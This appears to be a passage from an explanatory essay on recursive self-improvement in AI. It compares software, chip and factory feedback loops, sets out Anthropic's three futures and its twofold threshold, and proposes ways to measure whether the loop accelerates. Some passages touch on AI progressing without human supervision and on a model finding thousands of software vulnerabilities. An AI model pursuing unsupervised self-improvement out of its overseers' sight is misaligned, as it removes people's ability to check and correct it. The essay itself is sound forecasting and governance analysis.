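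Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the argument applies to any machine that can do most human work. Hanson stresses that the argument does not depend on machines becoming more intelligent.

### Millions of copies

AI agents are now the more likely source of such workers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents simultaneously. The world has about ten million human researchers. Today's agents cannot replace them one for one, but if people brought AI to that level without its help, copies could start running almost immediately.

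AI systems might do the most good outside research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that researchers must also carry out long projects, handle images and equipment, and remember context. An AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too, and those jobs make up far more of the economy. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary and critique of their essay, they also point out that research and development has contributed only about 20 per cent of labour productivity growth.

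*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, makes the case that the copies would transform science even without a software loop. It runs as follows:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in those ten years.
3. Once AI matches all human researchers together, AI research effort would grow ten-millionfold in the next decade, even on conservative assumptions.

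The conservative case assumes no software loop and no growth in the compute used for training. Of the ten-millionfold growth, a factor of 1,000 comes from having more chips to run AI on and a factor of 10,000 from more efficient algorithms. The second factor is a generous assumption for a world without the loop, because somebody has to keep finding those algorithms. Without the algorithmic gains, the growth in chips is just enough for the simple calculation, but it falls well short of the factor of 10,000 that the paper requires once it allows for slow physical experiments.

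A century of progress in a decade would count as a singularity in the broad sense, whether or not any AI designed another. The paper illustrates this pace by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

All this requires AI to reach human level first, and human researchers might get it there. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that investment, data, hardware and energy can probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. Staff growth will be harder to maintain. Tadepalli estimates that the leading laboratories have been multiplying their staff by about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 employees would need more than six million after ten years. If staff grew by 20 per cent a year instead, Tadepalli's returns ratio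 implies that software efficiency would also grow by little more than 20 per cent a year, compared with about 150 per cent now. People can therefore keep improving AI for a long time, but not at today's pace unless AI does more of the work.

### What survives if the software loop fails

In the Forethought paper on three types of intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops:

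- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the equipment and power plants they need.

The second and third can work even if the first fails. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. Chip research has a returns ratio too, and the two ratios add because better software and better chips both increase AI labour. If software has a ratio of 0.6, software progress would fade on its own. But if chip technology has a ratio of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and the combined loop accelerates, provided manufacturers keep replacing the old chips.

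The historical ratio for chips looks much higher than 0.5. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor numbers grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind them, which gives a ratio of about 5. The same simple method overstated the returns to research on chess programs, and silicon is much closer to its limits now than in 1971. But the combined loop would still accelerate even if this estimate were several times too high.

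A singularity without recursive self-improvement would start slowly and then accelerate. A new chip usually takes more than a year to get from design to data centre, compared with months for a new model, and faster researchers could shorten only the chip's design work.

Chip production is slower still, but it requires no new ideas. If a complex of mines, power plants and chip factories takes three years to build a copy of itself, compute doubles every three years with today's technology. At first, this would be slower than current growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute now grows almost fourfold a year, mostly because companies spend more on it. But that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, whereas self-copying factories can make the economy itself grow. Any lasting improvement in technology would then make each doubling shorter than the last, until the factories ran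 short of materials or energy, or could not copy themselves any faster.

Even a software loop that fails by itself would amplify the growth in chips. When compute doubles, AI labour doubles, which leads to some further gain in efficiency, which adds more AI labour, and so on. In Jones's model, with AI doing all the research, the growth eventually settles at these rates if compute doubles every year:

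| Returns ratio for software | Yearly growth in AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times |

If labour and experiments matter equally, the last figure drops to about 4.6 times. In every row, growth fades once the supply of compute stops growing. So if the software loop fails, AI progress is still faster than human research, but the companies and countries that make chips control its speed.

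### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026, Anthropic described the same fork from inside a laboratory. It set out three futures.

In the first scenario, progress stalls and existing AI spreads through the economy. This might happen because more compute and data do not produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Even so, a company with 100 employees could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic thinks this scenario would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but it considers a stall unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off yet. This is weak evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, growth that is heading for a plateau also looks exponential at first.

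In the second future, AI does most of the development work, while people choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where AI is heading. It expects 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but it also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still did 5 per cent of the work at the old speed, output could increase at most 20-fold. For a 100-fold increase, people's share would have to shrink to 1 per cent, and for a 1,000-fold increase, to 0.1 per cent, so each decision would have to direct far more work than it does today.

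The third future is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress depends on compute and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people mostly oversee and check the work. Even then, Anthropic expects daily life to change more slowly than work in the laboratory. Learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and greater intelligence could not bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution.

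The three futures differ in how much people still do, so they are more like points on a scale than a choice between a loop and no loop. In the second, people are still part of the loop, which might make AI research several times faster even if it is too weak to sustain itself.

### Danger before self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement may also matter less than it seems because AI could become dangerous before it can improve itself. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger explain that MIRI, where both worked, used the idea mainly to answer people who doubted that AI could go far beyond human ability, and never claimed that AI had to improve itself first. The first general AI might be so convoluted that it could not work out how to redesign itself, yet still be able to invent a technology that could kill everyone. Soares and Bensinger think the main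 lesson of the deep-learning years is that people might "fumble their way" to such a system without understanding intelligence.

A commenter objects that this rewrites history, because MIRI's predecessor planned to build a seed AI. The objection seems fair, but it does not affect the argument about danger. Salib also accepts that people might create dangerous superintelligent AI without help from AI.

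Claude Mythos Preview is a milder example. Anthropic reports that in its first weeks of use, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software. An attacker could do great harm with that ability, and the model acquired it while people were still directing its development.

The natural reply is that people would still have more time and warning without a loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives Davidson's rough estimate, from March 2025, that a software loop would most likely squeeze three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Without the loop, people would have two more years, or perhaps nine, to learn from the intermediate models and pass laws.

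Without recursive self-improvement, there would be more time to respond to dangerous abilities, but advance warning is less certain. It depends on those abilities appearing in a weak form first, and on someone noticing. Several companies and countries might also have the same dangerous ability within a year, because no self-improvement loop would widen the leader's advantage. The risk would therefore shift from one runaway project toward many people misusing similar systems.

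### With and without the loop

The table compares a strong software loop with a world in which AI reaches human level but cannot keep improving itself through software alone.

| | With a strong software loop | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years of AI progress in months, with the wider economy following later | AI improves at the pace of chips and human research, but the economy could still double within months or a few years |
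| What sets the pace | Training time, experiments and existing compute | Factories, electricity, robots and research staff |
| Who can take part | At first, the few developers with the best models and the most chips | Also chipmakers, power companies, manufacturers and anyone who can rent AI workers |
| How visible the approach is | Mostly hidden inside companies | Visible in construction, electricity use, prices and employment |
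| Where growth stops | At the best algorithms for the available chips, then at physical limits | Perhaps at human-level minds in vast numbers, with the same physical limits on the economy |
| Which controls work | Waits before internal use, inspectors inside companies, limits on compute | Limits on chips and energy, testing before release, rules on use |

The rows on pace and visibility give the best support for the strong claim that the loop determines the whole shape of a singularity. A software loop could run for months in existing buildings, and outsiders might learn of it only if the company told them, whereas chip factories take years to build and can be counted in satellite photographs.

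The speed of AI progress depends on recursive self-improvement, but the speed of economic growth depends mainly on how quickly machines can build more machines. Once AI and robots can do the work, that rate is the same with or without recursive self-improvement. If Hanson is right that such an economy could double in weeks, a world with human-level machines doing the work would change faster than one where a much smarter AI had to wait for ordinary construction firms.

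The row on participation is also less clear-cut than it looks. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models today, when the loop is weak at best. A strong loop could widen their lead, but not everyone would be able to train frontier models without one. Whoever owns the chips, factories and energy would instead have more power, and there might be just as few of these owners.

The economy would eventually run into the same shortages of energy and matter with or without recursive self-improvement, but recursive self-improvement might determine how intelligent the minds in that economy are. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If people can build AI only as good as themselves and that AI can build nothing better, a billion copies might have a similar limit. They would still be formidable, since human civilisation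 also consists of many human-level minds.

Some controls also depend on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period would apply only if it happened, while testing for dangerous abilities would apply either way. Limits on compute would have more time to take effect without it. An international pause is hard to verify because, as Anthropic notes, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. If progress had to wait for new chip factories, inspectors could watch the factories instead.

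## Which measurements could settle the question?

The four claims behind recursive self-improvement need different kinds of evidence. One clear case is enough to prove that an agent can design something more capable than itself. A failed attempt shows only that one method failed, and proving that no method can work would take a theorem, which nobody has found.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
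|---|---|---|
| An agent can design something more capable than itself | One clear case | A theorem |
| Its successor can do the same | A chain of successors, for as many rounds as it lasts | Chains that keep ending at the same level, whatever the method |
| The gains do not shrink away | Steady gains over many rounds | Shrinking gains from many different methods |
| The rounds come quickly | A record of dates | A slow step that nobody can shorten |

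A stall in self-improvement is easy to misread as evidence of a general limit. SPIN, which trains a model to write like people, levelled off because it had a fixed target, so its stall is weak evidence about methods without one. Stalls would be stronger evidence of a general limit if systems with different designs and training data all stopped at about the same level.

### What no measurement can show

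In the Forethought paper on growth in rounds, Ord concludes from his theorem that returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm singular growth nor rule it out. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose the exponent p in the simple growth equation is 1.1 until software is a thousand times more efficient, and 0.8 after that. All the early measurements would match a curve that reaches infinity, but the actual curve never would. If the two values came in the opposite order, the early measurements would match a fading loop, but growth would later become singular.

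Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time could fall. But when returns are close to 1, tiny differences lead to completely different futures, and measurements of intelligence are rough. If the true returns ratio is 1.05 and the estimate could be off by 0.3, we can't tell from the estimate whether the true ratio is above or below 1.

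This matters less than it may seem, because hardly anyone expects AI to improve infinitely. Governments need to know whether it is likely to improve tenfold or a thousandfold in the next few years, and finite measurements can help answer that. The table shows how to interpret five such measurements.

| Measurement | Fading loop | Steady loop | Accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each model trains the next | Each percentage gain is smaller than the last | Equal percentage gains | Growing percentage gains |
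| Trials that vary labour and compute separately | Extra labour soon stops helping | Extra labour helps just enough to offset harder ideas | Extra labour more than offsets harder ideas |
| Generation times | Rounds get no shorter, and gains shrink | Rounds reach a minimum length, and gains hold up | Rounds keep getting shorter, and gains hold up |
| Pace of progress after allowing for compute | Falls back towards the old pace | Stays at a new, faster pace | Keeps rising |
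| Skill at choosing problems and judging results | Stops improving | Keeps up with harder problems | Improves faster than the problems get harder |

### Letting each model build the next

The most direct test is a chain of at least three generations:

1. Model A trains model B with a fixed amount of compute, in a fixed time and without human help.
2. B trains C under the same conditions, and C trains D.
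3. Researchers measure how good all four are at AI research, using problems that none of them has seen.
4. In a separate run, A does all three rounds of work itself.

In the separate run, A does all three rounds of redesign, much as the original agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment's comparison run. If the chain does better, the successors are better designers than A. If the two runs tie, A could have achieved the same result by itself.

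Suppose the researchers measure each gain in doublings of software efficiency:

| Gains in the three rounds | Ratio of each gain to the last | Total improvement | Kind of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.4 times | Fading |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 8 times | Steady |
| 1, 1.5, 2.25 | 1.5 | 27 times | Accelerating |

Differences this large would be easy to see, but smaller ones would not. Suppose each measurement of efficiency is accurate to about 10 per cent. The change from one gain to the next depends on three measurements, with the middle one counted twice, so its error is √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 times as large, or about a third of a doubling. Two chains would be enough to show that the gains halve every round. But with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each gain would start out only 7 per cent larger than the last, and distinguishing this from a steady loop would take about ninety chains.

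The early gains could also mislead. If A starts with inefficient training code, the first round will produce large gains and later rounds much smaller ones. A was also trained on descriptions of many methods that people invented, so the chain might improve quickly until it has used them all. A longer chain, starting from code that experts have already tuned, would reduce both problems.

Nobody has published a test of this kind on a leading model. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found few loops that ran without human review. They know of none that measures one system as it improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research methods. They say measurement good enough for governance is the field's most neglected area. A company could be running a system through this sequence of improvements in private.

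One obstacle is the time and money needed to train the models. Small models are cheap to train but may be too weak to do research, so a chain of them could stall for reasons that don't apply to better models. Training several leading models from scratch would take many months. A leading model could instead improve its successor only through post-training, but that would leave out training from scratch, the slowest part of the loop. Safety is another obstacle, because a successful test with leading models would itself be unsupervised self-improvement.

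### Varying researchers and experiments separately

Past data gave Whitfill and Wu two opposite answers about whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. A trial could vary the two directly. Teams would work on the same research problem, some with more researchers and some with more compute for experiments. If the two inputs have equal weight, the standard formula predicts these outputs when only labour increases:

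| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Output with 4 times the labour | Output with 16 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.3 |

With four times the labour, a σ of 1 looks almost the same as a σ of 2. The trial therefore needs a very large increase in labour, which is impractical with people but fairly easy with AI agents.

The agents also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that runs their experiments as separate inputs, and a trial would have to do the same. Otherwise, teams with more agents would get extra compute that the trial didn't account for. Some teams should be limited to experiments on small models, and the people running the trial should later test every team's discoveries on a large one. That would help to show whether experiments must grow with the largest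 models to stay useful, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* identifies as a crucial unknown.

A short trial could make compute look more important than it is, because researchers who suddenly have fewer chips need time to learn to use them sparingly. It could also make self-improvement look sustainable when it would eventually slow down, since a few weeks of work may not use up the easy ideas.

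Whitfill and Wu announced plans in 2025 for randomised trials to measure σ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to make progress, because the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends randomised comparisons of people and AI, but warns that these take much more effort than staff surveys.

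### Timing each round

Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems with checkable answers. The useful interval is the time from when a company starts using one model for research to when it starts using the successor that this model helped build.

A few dates would not be enough to predict what comes next. Suppose the first two rounds take 12 and 6 months. If the rounds keep halving, the third takes 3 months. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the third takes 4. The two patterns differ by only a month in the third round, but only the halving pattern allows singular growth.

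Measurements of the time between model generations need to include the size of each gain, because a company could halve the interval by replacing each model after half as much improvement. Public release dates are a poor measure of this time, because companies use new models internally first and may release several versions of what is essentially one model.

The public record doesn't yet contain these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute, but not of generation time. Amodei's proposed wait would produce some of the missing figures, because a regulator would need to know when a company finished each model and began using it in order to enforce the wait.

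Companies may be reluctant to publish such figures for commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They think outside researchers can already use public sources to estimate staff numbers and how companies divide their compute.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the twofold acceleration threshold that, in METR's view, the company may already have crossed. Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The acceleration must also seem likely to continue. The company would also meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more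 than about five times the cost.

Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, which multiplied effective compute by 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year.

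Meeting the threshold would show that progress had sped up, but not that it would keep speeding up. If Yudkowsky's k stayed at 0.5, the loop would permanently double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining. A second doubling, without faster growth in compute, would be much stronger evidence of an accelerating loop.

A doubling can also have other causes, as the earlier speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that speed-up as 90 per cent on Epoch's own index, starting in April 2024, and 40 per cent on METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

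The choice of dates matters too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that the gain in capability in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview was equivalent to raising the time horizon from about 12 hours to 87. As its title implies, that is more than four times the normal pace, whereas METR's main analysis of a whole year gives 1.9 times. The time horizon is also risky to extrapolate. Ord points out that, like the average number of tasks between mistakes, it could become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

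Compute for research is harder to account for than compute for training. METR ruled out faster growth in training runs as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. But Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026). Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to less than half.

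In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress with no extra compute would require 3^(1/0.55) ≈ 7.4 times as much labour. If Anthropic increased both together, three times as much of each would be enough. Monthly records of the compute Anthropic used for experiments would help to settle which of these happened.

Cotra reports that Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks Anthropic has already met it, but outsiders can't check because of Anthropic's redactions.

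### Choosing problems and judging results

Recursive self-improvement without people requires models that can decide which ideas are worth testing. Chan and colleagues observe that most benchmarks measure software engineering rather than this ability. They cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

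Such tests can show how much a model's judgement is worth. If the quality of ideas and the model's ratings both follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the model picks the better of two random ideas with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The same ρ determines how much a laboratory gains by generating a hundred ideas and pursuing the one that the model rates highest:

| Better idea picked from a pair | Correlation, ρ | Gain from picking the best of 100, in standard deviations |
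|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.4 |

One useful measurement is how accurately AI models predict which of two research ideas will work better. At 50 per cent accuracy they would be guessing, and a million AI researchers could produce ideas without helping a laboratory choose which to try. Rising accuracy from one generation of models to the next would be evidence that recursive self-improvement can continue, especially if the ideas were new to the models, since models that had already read the results could answer from memory.

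Models look less capable when they are tested on real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees on tasks from its own work, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Anthropic's comparisons of its models' decisions with those of its researchers are a useful start, but the company selected moments when the researchers had chosen badly or well. A random sample of decisions would be more informative, though people would still have picked the projects in which the decisions arose. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking whether an idea works from choosing which ideas deserve a test, and note that better checking does not solve the problem of choosing.

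A fairer test would give models and experienced researchers equal budgets for several months and let them choose their own questions. Independent judges would then compare the results without knowing who had produced them. The judges might still undervalue work whose importance becomes clear only years later, as people do when judging each other's research.
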